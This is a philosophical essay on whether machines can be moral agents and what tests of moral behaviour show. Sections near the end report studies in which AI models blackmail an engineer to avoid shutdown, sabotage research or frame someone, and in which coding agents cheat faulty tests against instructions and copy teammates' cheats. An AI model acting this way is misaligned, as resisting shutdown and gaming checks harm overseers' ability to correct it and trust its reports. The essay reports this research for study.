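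Corporations show that an agent doesn't need a brain of its own, but not that an agent can exist without any minds. Functionalism is a stronger objection to Johnson's argument. Neither objection supports the minimal definition, because a cash machine has no state that works like a belief about its customers' interests, and it cannot judge what is right.

### Free choice and knowledge of right and wrong

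Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, sets out the conditions that he thinks philosophers generally accept. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely, and it must know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong takes four abilities:

- understanding moral concepts such as "obligatory", "wrong" and "permissible"
- grasping basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people who have done nothing to deserve it
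- noticing the facts that make a principle relevant, such as that someone is pointing a loaded gun at a person's head
- applying the principles correctly in clear cases, such as setting fire to someone.

To choose freely, an agent must at least be the direct cause of its own behaviour. A man injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry doesn't freely choose what he does next. The fixed-rule medicine robot might meet this condition, since its program directly causes its reports. But in Coeckelbergh's summary of an earlier paper by Himma, free choice also requires the capacity to deliberate, which the robot lacks.

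None of these conditions mentions consciousness, but Himma thinks they all presuppose it. One of his arguments is about accountability:

1. A moral agent is accountable for what it does.
2. It makes sense to hold something accountable only if praise and punishment are rational responses to it.
3. They are rational responses only to beings that can feel such things as pride and shame.
4. So a moral agent must be conscious.

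Himma concludes that whether there can be artificial moral agents depends on whether machines can be conscious. That question matters more now than when he wrote, because language models at least appear to have the four abilities. They can explain what "obligatory" means and why refusing insulin is more serious than refusing a vitamin tablet. Anyone who wants to deny that they are moral agents has to argue mainly that they lack free choice or consciousness.

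Semler replies by separating what an agent deserves from what it can enjoy. Praising an agent that feels nothing is pointless if the aim is to make it happy, but the agent could still deserve praise for helping a stranger because it was the right thing to do. Blame can also serve a purpose even if the agent feels no shame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, and that a useful one would be able to interpret people's blame and respond to it properly.

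Himma could answer that blaming a robot is only a way of correcting it. Engineers also correct a missile that drifts off course, and nobody thinks they are blaming it. To reply, a defender of unfeeling moral agents has to explain how a robot that responds to blame differs from the missile. A natural suggestion is that the robot treats blame as pointing out a reason to act differently.

### Acting for the right reasons

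Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) deny that machines can respond to reasons in this way. They were writing about autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a post on the philosopher John Danaher's blog, sets out one of their arguments as follows:

1. Autonomous weapons can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that an exhaustive list of principles could capture it.
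2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

To support the claim about codifiability, they cite the philosopher John McDowell, who held that however carefully someone draws up a moral code, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases.

Danaher objects that a machine can infer its own principles from examples, as the language-model robot did from the nurses' verdicts. This objection has become much stronger since 2015. Purves and colleagues could reply that a trained model still follows instructions, since it runs on a computer. That reply would make "codifiable" mean only that a computer could carry out the process, and McDowell's point about moral codes doesn't show that moral judgement is uncodifiable in that sense.

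Their other argument grants that a weapon might one day choose its targets as well as any human:

1. Whoever makes life-and-death decisions in war should act for the right reasons.
2. Autonomous weapons cannot act for reasons at all.
3. So there is a serious moral objection to letting them make such decisions.

Danaher tests Purves and colleagues' objection by imagining a soldier who has sound moral judgement but is slow, and picks the wrong target 20% of the time. A weapon that cannot use moral reasons picks the wrong target only 5% of the time. It is hard to believe that the soldier's better reasons justify 150 more wrong targets in every 1,000 decisions, and Purves and colleagues accept that other considerations could outweigh their objection.

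*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further, arguing that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Real soldiers sometimes act out of hatred or revenge. Simpson's *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024) also argues that Purves and colleagues' argument is unsound.

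The 2022 reply is about which weapons to use, and it doesn't support the idea that the weapons are moral agents. Their inability to act for bad reasons is part of its case for using them. Someone who wants to show that a machine can be a moral agent has to challenge the premise that machines cannot act for reasons.

### What responding to reasons would take

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts. The agent must notice morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against an act, and be able to change its decision in response, so that it would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. Semler gives the example of Aleks, who can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would hurt nobody. If he sees that the bystander would get hurt but gives this no weight, he has noticed the relevant feature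 without recognising it as a reason.

Suppose the man's doctor cancelled his blood thinner yesterday because he had started to bleed. When the medicine robot offers him the drug today, he sensibly refuses. The fixed-rule robot reports him anyway, because blood thinners are on its list. A robot that responded to the danger itself would take account of the bleeding, which removes the reason for a report, and would not report him.

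A longer list would correct this mistake, but the fixed-rule robot would still respond only to entries on the list. A functional account of acting for reasons should therefore require the robot to represent the danger and to use that representation both in this decision and in others, such as whether to call an ambulance. The robot doesn't have to feel anything to meet this requirement, but the account differs from a behavioural one because it concerns how the robot works inside.

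Semler also requires moral understanding, because someone could weigh reasons by following a moral rulebook without grasping why those reasons matter. Semler takes the list of abilities this involves from the philosopher Alison Hills. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and work out what it implies for similar cases. A person could do all this without feeling anything at the time, but it is less clear whether someone who had never felt anything could.

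### Véliz's moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It could give to charity or betray its friends, but it would feel neither pleasure nor guilt. She argues that it could not be a moral agent, and that the same is true of algorithms:

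1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To do so, it must understand what its acts do to others and care about it.
3. Only a being that has felt pleasure and pain can do this.
4. Zombies and algorithms have never felt anything.
5. So they are not moral agents.

If a zombie steps off a woman's foot when she says that it hurts, Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the reason she gave, because it has never been in pain. An agent need not have felt the same pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but only because other experiences have taught them what pain is like. For a machine that feels nothing, Véliz says, "values" would be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their weights. The duty-weigher fits that description. She also concludes that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are the same class, because nothing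 without feelings could identify ethical problems and respond well to them.

People now often get language models to change their answers by arguing with them. This weakens some of Véliz's other evidence, which is that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons and that people can only program it. She could reply that the model treats an argument as just more input and doesn't care about it, but her objection would then depend entirely on the claim about feelings.

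Véliz considers the objection that there is nothing more to being a moral agent than acting like one. She replies that machines may never act like moral agents, because they follow proxies for moral reasons. For example, a program told not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and programmers cannot foresee every exception. This is a reasonable worry about machines, but it doesn't apply to zombies, which by definition behave exactly as people do. She also replies that if we blame algorithms, the people who built them will escape responsibility. This is a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it doesn't show that algorithms aren't moral agents. A gang member is still a moral agent even if blaming him lets his boss go free.

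### Semler's agent without feelings

Semler argues that an entity could have everything moral agency requires without being conscious. The argument takes four capacities in turn:

- Action: drivers press the brake without being aware of it. There is also nothing it feels like to believe that Switzerland is a country, or to want a marker so as to write on a whiteboard.
- Moral concepts: people can know that sandpaper is rough without having touched it. Similarly, someone could know that people in pain want it to stop, and that causing pain is bad, without knowing what pain feels like.
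- Responsiveness to moral reasons: people can recognise a violation of someone's rights from a written description, without feeling anything about it.
- Moral understanding: people understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

Véliz has a good answer to the last example, which is that people can extrapolate from their own experience of suffering even if they don't know what it is like to be an octopus. Even people born unable to feel physical pain have felt fear and disappointment. Semler acknowledges that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that such a being is possible is partly speculative. Semler more modestly concludes that the burden of proof has shifted to those who think some experience is necessary, who should explain what it adds to knowing that pain is bad, why it is bad,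 and how people react to it.

Véliz argues that experience makes us care. She follows David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally and that passions are also necessary. Semler replies that an agent without feelings could still want other people to be well off. Semler also cites a theory descended from Hume's, on which a desire is a state that works with beliefs to produce action, whatever it feels like. A machine could have a desire in this sense. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether desire requires feeling. If caring about someone requires being able to feel bad when she suffers, Semler's agent does not care about anyone, even if it helps people.

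Semler sees no clear reason why a zombie's lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible if it injures someone, knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to pay for the harm. But this zombie lacks only experience. It has beliefs and moral concepts, and it can change its conduct in response to reasons.

A cash machine satisfies the minimal definition but lacks all four capacities, and Semler says that neither cash machines nor simple chatbots are moral agents. Semler also holds that broader accounts without these capacities, such as Floridi and Sanders', still need a justification for omitting them. Denying that moral agents must be conscious is therefore not enough to defend the definition.

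Semler mentions interpretationism, the theory that having beliefs is a matter of behaving in the appropriate patterns. If this is right, behaviour alone could be enough for some of what Semler requires, but the patterns would have to be rich. To count as believing that the man is in danger, a robot would have to do many things that make sense only in the light of that belief, which is much more than reliably avoiding wrong acts.

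### Whether ethics is personal

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. With further treatment, his father would probably live for another ten years in worse health. Without it, he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps well that night. Sparrow thinks this is a caricature of moral reasoning, but he sees nothing shallow about a man who relies on an app to calculate the interest on a mortgage.

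Sparrow explains the difference with an idea from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Anyone who is good at arithmetic could do the mortgage calculation in the man's place. But Adam's decision is his own, and if he comes to regret it, the remorse will be his whatever advice he took. Sparrow then argues that machines cannot be ethical:

1. To act ethically, one must be able to face moral decisions that are one's own in this way.
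2. A decision can be one's own in this way only if it makes sense to think one might feel remorse about it.
3. It makes no sense to think this of a machine, because guilt could not blight its life and it has no face or body that could express remorse as ours do.
4. So machines cannot act ethically.

Adam's story supports this less than it seems to. He would have been just as shallow if he had phoned a wise aunt, done what she said without thinking, and slept well, yet the aunt would still be a moral agent. Sparrow agrees that nobody's advice could relieve Adam of responsibility, but he thinks a person's advice can have a moral authority that an app's cannot, because the person's life gives weight to their words. That may be true, but someone can be a moral agent with hardly any moral authority, as a glib nineteen-year-old is.

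The argument therefore depends on remorse. An unrepentant murderer is not a counterexample, because it makes sense to imagine him feeling remorse one day. The requirement of an expressive body is harder to accept. We can believe that a completely paralysed woman who communicates through a computer is sorry for something she did. Sparrow could say that we believe her because we know what human beings are like, but then the kind of being she is matters rather than her ability to show remorse in her face.

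Critics have also questioned whether remorse is relevant to moral agency. Sparrow notes that Hellström (2013), for instance, disputes his related claim that nobody can hold machines responsible for moral decisions. Sparrow replies that such critics have too thin an idea of responsibility. Semler's view that theories centred on relationships may concern a part of morality other than moral agency suggests another objection to requiring remorse. Guilt and forgiveness matter a great deal in how people live together, but a being incapable of guilt might still be able to do wrong.

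### Behaviour as evidence and behaviour as the thing itself

Sparrow thinks that no amount of output could remove our doubts about what is going on inside a machine. But we cannot observe other people's feelings directly either. Danaher's ethical behaviourism starts from this point. An argument of this kind runs as follows:

1. We cannot observe other people's minds, only their behaviour.
2. We are nevertheless justified in treating other people as having moral standing.
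3. So behaviour can be enough to justify treating something in this way.
4. So if a machine behaves as people do, we should treat it in the same way.

Danaher writes about moral status, mainly whether robots can be moral patients, but others make similar arguments about agency. Behdadi and Munthe describe a proposal by Johansson, who accepts that moral agents may need beliefs, desires and perhaps even consciousness. Johansson argues that if a machine shows the usual outward signs of these, we should treat it as if it had them.

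Johansson treats behaviour only as evidence of moral agency, much as a rash is evidence of measles. As Behdadi and Munthe describe them, Floridi and Sanders make the stronger claim that because we identify moral agents by observable features, those features are what moral agency involves.

Suppose a robot thought to run on a language model has acted like a conscientious nurse for years, and engineers then discover that all its replies came from an enormous list somebody wrote in advance. If its behaviour was only evidence of moral agency, we should now change our minds about whether it is a moral agent, but the list makes no difference if moral agency is just a matter of behaving well. Most people would probably change their minds, which suggests that they were treating behaviour as evidence.

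The minimal definition needs the stronger claim to define what a moral agent is. Ethical behaviourism doesn't make that claim, because it concerns what we are justified in believing and how we should treat things. It also sets a much higher standard of behaviour than the minimal definition does. A cash machine avoids cheating its customers, but it doesn't behave enough like a person to meet that standard.

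The argument is open to doubt even as a claim about evidence. We also know that other people have brains like ours and grew up much as we did. A language model learned from human writing, so it could express guilt convincingly whether or not it felt any. Véliz accepts that caution may be in order if machines ever become very similar to us, but she thinks they would probably need bodies like ours. In 2021, she thought that algorithms resembled people only in some of the tasks they performed.

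### Conclusions about existing machines

Johnson, Purves and colleagues, Véliz and Sparrow all deny that existing machines are moral agents, and Sparrow struggles to imagine that any machine ever could be. In 2017, Laukyte thought that artificial agents did not do the practical reasoning that moral judgement requires, but she saw no reason why they could not develop the ability. Semler thinks an artificial moral agent without consciousness is possible in principle, but expects it to be very hard to build.

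Behdadi and Munthe consider the whole dispute confused and of limited use in deciding how to treat machines. They would rather ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible. Véliz finds this unsatisfying. She says we have practical reasons to ask whether machines are moral agents, because if they are not, someone else has to answer for what they do.

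Most of these writers had much simpler systems in mind than the language models of 2026. One of Véliz's examples is an algorithm that finds customers for expensive, low-quality US colleges by looking for people in the poorest postal codes who have clicked on payday loan advertisements. The algorithm does not consider whether it is right to prey on these people, and it cannot refuse the task. A language model given the same task might well point out that the campaign exploits vulnerable people, and might refuse to help. Véliz would say that the model doesn't care what happens to these people, while Semler would ask whether it has any beliefs about them.

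## What tests of moral behaviour can show

If good behaviour is enough to make a machine an AMA, we should be able to test which machines qualify. Some researchers ask people to judge what a machine says about moral questions. Others put a machine in a position to do wrong and see what it does. But a test covers only some situations, and the minimal definition concerns what a machine is capable of.

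### The Moral Turing Test

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a Moral Turing Test, which restricts the conversation to morality. If judges can't tell the machine's answers from a person's, the machine has moral intelligence by at least some definitions. The test is attractive partly because nobody has to decide which ethical theory is correct. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both be judges, because they only have to guess which answers are the machine's.

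Allen and his colleagues doubted this version. A machine could fail by giving better answers than people do, since the judges would then recognise it. Human behaviour is also a low standard. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics*, draw on Allen and colleagues to argue that a machine could pass while being as fallible as we are, and that we want robots to be more reliable.

Allen and his colleagues therefore suggested a comparative Moral Turing Test, in which judges say whether a machine or a person is more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the person, so it is no longer penalised for being too good. But the judges now have to rely on their own moral views. In a town that approved of slavery, they might rate a machine that returned runaways to their owners above an abolitionist.

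A comparison over many cases can also hide a terrible mistake. Judges might prefer a medicine robot to a nurse in 99 cases out of 100, even if the robot let a patient die in the remaining case. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm describe a stricter aim, to find out which agent is "unfailingly more moral" across a set of situations.

They also think passing such a test would be only an early step towards an AMA. In their view, a genuine ethical decision-maker must be able to put its own interests ahead of morality. A machine could pass by reasoning correctly about free choices even if it could not make such choices itself.

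### GPT-4 and the undergraduates

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran what they believed was the first systematic version of both tests. They analysed answers from 286 of the 299 US adults who completed the survey. Each participant read ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. Five of the acts were moral transgressions, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five broke social conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. An undergraduate wrote one passage in each pair, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the other. The researchers picked the best student answers from a class of 68 but used GPT-4's first answer every time.

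Participants first compared the passages without knowing that a machine had written any of them. They rated GPT-4 higher on seven of ten measures, including virtue, fairness, intelligence and trustworthiness, and had no clear preference on compassion, emotion or bias. The margins were fairly small. Scores ranged from −10, for someone who preferred GPT-4 in all ten pairs, to 10, for someone who always preferred the student. The median was −3 for intelligence and −1 for virtue, so the typical participant chose GPT-4 as more virtuous just one more time than they chose the students.

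The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. The typical participant got seven out of ten right. GPT-4 had passed the comparative test but failed the original one, as Allen and his colleagues had feared a good machine might.

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of GPT-4's answers may have helped participants identify it, but their data give some reason to doubt this. Participants preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly when the passages were about moral transgressions, yet they were slightly better at identifying GPT-4 when the passages were about conventions. Style is a simpler explanation, since about 70% of participants mentioned word choice and as many mentioned length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324, and this extra length may also have raised GPT-4's quality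 ratings.

Whatever the explanation, the participants were judging short arguments and didn't see GPT-4 do anything. Few people need an argument to believe that armed robbery is wrong.

### Later studies of moral judgement

In that experiment, nobody had told GPT-4 to sound human. Language models can now pass the general Turing test, as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports, so a model instructed to write like a hurried undergraduate might well have fooled more people. Failure on the original moral test may therefore reflect a model's writing style more than its morals.

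Other researchers instead measure how closely a model's moral verdicts match people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings. The paper also cites work in which a later model, GPT-4o, agreed closely with people from various cultures, although participants could still tell its responses from human ones.

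Models that agree closely with people on average can still differ from them greatly. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models share most people's preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare, but in an exaggerated form. If 70% of people would spare the larger group, a model might spare it almost every time. The survey also reports that models' moral judgements change with the language of the question and the persona they are asked to adopt. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on these models, reports that their judgements about cases differ systematically from the principles they state. It also cites evidence that a model will produce moral arguments to suit whatever political identity the prompt mentions.

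*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the most awkward result for using resemblance to people as the standard. The study gave models 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Compared with the Americans, most models gave more weight to harm and fairness relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity. Within each company's range, the larger and more capable models were further from the human answers. Measuring the distance from the average American doesn't show whether this difference is moral progress, as a liberal might think, or bias, as a conservative might.

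Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethics of language models. They object that these evaluations mostly check whether models match human judgements about carefully prepared scenarios. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, add that researchers usually point out the morally important facts in the scenarios and rarely test whether a model notices when it needs more information. For example, a test question might include the fact that a man will die without the insulin he has just refused. A real medicine robot would have to pick out the refusal from a day of talk about football and the weather, and might have to ask which drug he meant.

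### Moral performance and moral competence

In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a paper in *Nature* on how to test for more than correct verdicts. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026).

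The researchers see several obstacles to testing competence. Models have in effect memorised the standard test questions and the experts' comments on them, so tests need new questions. Models are also brittle. In one case, they gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief answer in their own words. A good test would therefore repeat each scenario in different formats.

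A good test would also change the facts of a case, including some that matter morally and some that don't. Lying to your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning her surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A medicine robot should also ignore the day of the week unless, say, the nurse is away on Sundays, but it should take into account that the doctor cancelled the drug yesterday. The duty-weigher would rightly ignore the day, but it would also ignore the doctor's decision unless someone updated the drug's harm score.

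This kind of test can provide strong evidence against memorised answers. Suppose the robot's examiners vary 20 facts about a refusal, each with two possible values, giving 2²⁰, or just over a million, situations. If the robot behaves correctly in a thousand of them picked at random, it probably isn't relying on a list, because someone would have had to write nearly a million entries. A better explanation is that its decisions depend on the facts that matter.

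May does not think current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might. He and his co-authors argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a system will perform reliably on a large scale. If so, someone who cares only about behaviour still has a good reason to test for competence.

The researchers don't think a clever test can resolve moral disagreement between cultures. They suggest the world may need an international effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. The man and his daughter, who disagree about whether the robot should have reported him, would still need to agree on what counts as a pass.

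### A thousand trials without a failure

Suppose the medicine robot handles 1,000 refusals in a test and gets them all right. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

The robot could therefore still fail in up to about 0.3% of cases. If its failure rate were higher, a test of this length would have revealed at least one mistake more than 95% of the time. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

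Even a failure rate of 0.3% could mean many failures for a successful product, because it would face so many refusals. The last column of the table assumes that 10,000 robots each handle one refusal a day and fail at the highest rate consistent with the test results.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate left open | Failures a year among 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 108,000 |
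| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 11,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 1,100 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | About 110 |

Serious cases may also be rare. If one refusal in 200 involves insulin, a random sample of 1,000 refusals will include about five that do. Even if all five are reported correctly, the same formula shows that the failure rate for insulin could still be as high as 45%. Examiners can get a better estimate by testing insulin more often than it comes up in real life, but they have to know in advance that insulin is the drug to worry about.

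The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations the robot will face. A thousand rewordings of one refusal may amount to little more than a single trial, because the same flaw could affect all of them or none. If the examiners use only drugs that are on the market today, the 0.3% figure doesn't apply to drugs introduced next year. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm expect that people will always be able to find special cases outside a system's intended context in which it fails a moral test.

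What a test can show depends on what "capable of" means in the minimal definition. One correct report proves bare ability, and a successful test produces a clean record. A test can support a claim of reliability only for situations like those it included. Testing alone could establish full compliance only if the examiners tried every situation in the domain. They couldn't do this for the language-model robot, because its owner can phrase a refusal in endlessly many ways. However many phrasings they tried, another robot could respond identically to all of them and go wrong on the next.

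### Training for the test

Passing a test is weaker evidence if the builders trained the machine to pass it. Some researchers have treated the Moral Turing Test as a design goal. *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, for example, proposes training artificial agents in simple simulated worlds, including one where an agent learns to balance profit against fair dealing. The agent might learn to be fair in general, or only in worlds like that one.

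Researchers at Anthropic ran into this problem with their model Claude. In fictional tests, Claude and models from other companies had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to correct this, mostly using models whose initial training predated the publication of the scenario. They measured how often a model misbehaved in three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

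Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a temptation similar to the one in the test and didn't give in. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to prevent it.

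The researchers had more success with examples in which the AI wasn't tempted itself but gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. A small set of these examples lowered misbehaviour on the three tests as much as a set 28 times larger that resembled the tests, and the resulting model also did best in the broader audit. One explanation is that the model learned reasons that apply in many situations. The result doesn't prove that the model understands those reasons in the sense philosophers such as Véliz require. The explanations in the training data were the ones the AI gives users, and the researchers judged the result by the model's behaviour.

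The results of the original tests also depended on a morally irrelevant detail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A company that tested only the version with the name Claude would have underestimated how often the model misbehaved.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they were supposed to behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given the same examples could end up with different values if their documents had differed. Someone who saw only the examples would have expected the two models to behave alike.

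A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, misbehaved in 0% of these tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out situations in which it would take harmful actions that their evaluations don't detect.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

A machine that behaves well alone can also behave badly around others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Honest agents could report the fault, or hand in correct code and accept failing that test. Agents could pass it only by writing code that exploited the test, which the instructions forbade.

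When agents running on OpenAI's model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work, without changing the model or the rule against cheating. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid suggests that agents took the word "accepted" as permission. An employee might similarly conclude that nobody enforces a rule any more after her manager approves work that breaks it. This may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because most agents also copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected. Vaid also suggests that the record showed agents how to cheat on a faulty test that honest code couldn't pass.

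The habit sometimes carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem spread to 30% of agents where honest agents posted no warnings. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Someone who tested only the second problem and treated the agents as independent would have put the failure rate at no more than 0.1%.

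Models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Even so, 84 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3.5%.

All of Vaid's tasks involved programming, so they don't show what medicine robots would do. But the robots in a care home might well share a log. If one recorded a refused dose as taken and the system accepted the entry, the others might start doing the same, even if each had passed its tests alone. On the reliability reading of the minimal definition, whether such a robot is an AMA could then depend on whether the domain includes other robots.

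Vaid's results are evidence against the reliability of some machines, and therefore against calling them AMAs if the definition requires reliability. They don't show that the machines are not moral agents. Vaid compares them to people, who also break rules more readily when they see others do it and get away with it. A nurse who starts falsifying records because her colleagues do is still a moral agent, and we can blame her for it.

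### Testing, verifying and defining

Since outward tests have these limits, some critics would rather examine how a machine reaches its decisions. Citing a similar objection by Arnold and Scheutz, Thomas and Hussain (2023) object in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* that versions of the Moral Turing Test measure how well a machine talks about morality, not what it does. Their objection applies to the experiment with GPT-4, but not to a test in which judges compare what a robot and a nurse did over a month.

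Arnold and Scheutz also object to tests based on imitation. A machine could deceive the judges or reason badly and still pass, and one capable of behaving better than people could pass without doing so. They argue instead for verification, in which engineers would design a system so that others can follow its reasoning, hold it to account and reliably predict from that reasoning what it will do.

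Verification is easy for the fixed-rule robot because anyone can read its list of rules. It is much harder for the language-model robot, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Engineers who check the process still need a moral standard to tell which decisions are right.

A defender of the minimal definition can welcome verification. Under the definition, behaviour makes something an AMA, but there may be ways to predict that behaviour other than watching it. Similarly, we care whether a bridge will hold a lorry, and we can find out by studying the plans.

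Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, defends the test more directly, arguing that passing it is enough to show that an AI acts morally, though an AI that fails may act morally too. On this view, GPT-4's failure doesn't rule out that it acts morally, which seems right if the participants recognised it by the length of its answers.

A test meant to be sufficient for moral agency must exclude machines that are not moral agents. A fraud program that had learned to talk like a decent person could pass a short conversation about ethics and then continue defrauding pensioners. Bohn's position is much more plausible if the test lasts a long time and includes situations where the machine could gain by doing wrong.

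Diane Proudfoot criticised Bohn's defence later in 2024, in a paper called *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test*, and Bohn answered in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). The comparison with Turing's test is important because philosophers disagree about what passing even that would show. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* describes three views, which one can adapt to morality:

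- On the behaviourist view, there is nothing more to thinking than behaving as if you think. The moral version is that there is nothing more to being a moral agent than behaving like one.
- On the inductive view, success is evidence that the machine can imitate or duplicate the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. Similarly, good behaviour could be evidence of whatever makes people moral agents.
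- On the response-dependence view, which the encyclopedia attributes to Proudfoot, a machine thinks if we react to it in the game as a thinking thing. A moral version would resemble Coeckelbergh's virtual agency.

The response-dependence view makes a machine's status depend on some rather superficial features. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, people see a language model as more human-like when it expresses emotions, offers personal opinions or sounds confident. A company could add all three to a model without changing its moral decisions.

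The inductive view fits most of the research on language models, including May's idea of competence. If a robot responds correctly to a thousand new combinations of facts, we have good evidence that it is sensitive to what matters morally. Someone who thinks moral agency also requires feelings will want evidence of those.

The minimal definition is a correct account of what a moral agent is only if the behaviourist view is true, and no test can establish that view. Suppose the language-model robot handled every refusal correctly for a century, in every home and alongside every kind of robot. A behaviourist would say that behaving this way is all there is to being a moral agent, while Véliz would say that the robot still doesn't care whether the man lives. They would agree about everything the robot had done, so more testing would not settle their disagreement.

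## Which purposes the definition serves, and how it could be strengthened

Whether the minimal definition is adequate depends on what people use it for and on what kind of definition it is. A hospital can buy a robot to report dangerous refusals without deciding whether good behaviour makes the robot a moral agent, but a court deciding who is to blame for a missed report may find that question harder to avoid.

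### Three readings of the definition

Each of Semler's three groups of accounts suggests a way to read the minimal definition. Separatists, such as Wallach and Allen, use "artificial moral agent" as a separate label. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), several authors borrow the word "agent" from software engineering in this way, so their usage doesn't raise questions of rights and responsibility.

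Revisionists, including Floridi and Sanders as well as Coeckelbergh, change the concept of moral agency. Accommodating writers keep the traditional concept but disagree about whether machines can meet it. Laukyte thinks they could, while Véliz thinks algorithms cannot. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models cannot meet it either. He accepts that we can judge their outputs by moral norms, but argues that a model isn't committed to anything it says and that sampling at random from probable outputs is not making a choice.

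The minimal definition works best as a separatist one, because a label for the systems in a survey only has to be useful and not misleading.

Machines now do a great deal of good and harm, and Brey's term "moral factor" covers this without calling them agents. This weakens a revisionist argument that the concept of moral agency must change to account for their effects. A revision should also keep a concept's central cases, and if "capable of" means "reliable", this one no longer counts the poisoner as a moral agent. On the accommodating reading, a defender must claim that moral agency has always been a matter of good behaviour and explain why a cash machine isn't a counterexample.

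### Surveying and specifying systems

A survey of machine ethics needs a wide definition that readers can easily apply. Defining AMAs by their conformity to moral standards suits this purpose, but only if everyone in the survey uses "AMA" in the same way. Reiter and colleagues quote the minimal definition and then review ten recent papers. They count one that openly favours developing AMAs, two that oppose it and seven that are neutral. The paper in favour is by Formosa and Ryan, and one of the two against is by van Wynsberghe and Robbins. Under the minimal definition, these two papers disagree much less than they appear to in the count. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want safe machines, many of which are AMAs by that definition, and object only to machines that reason about morality.

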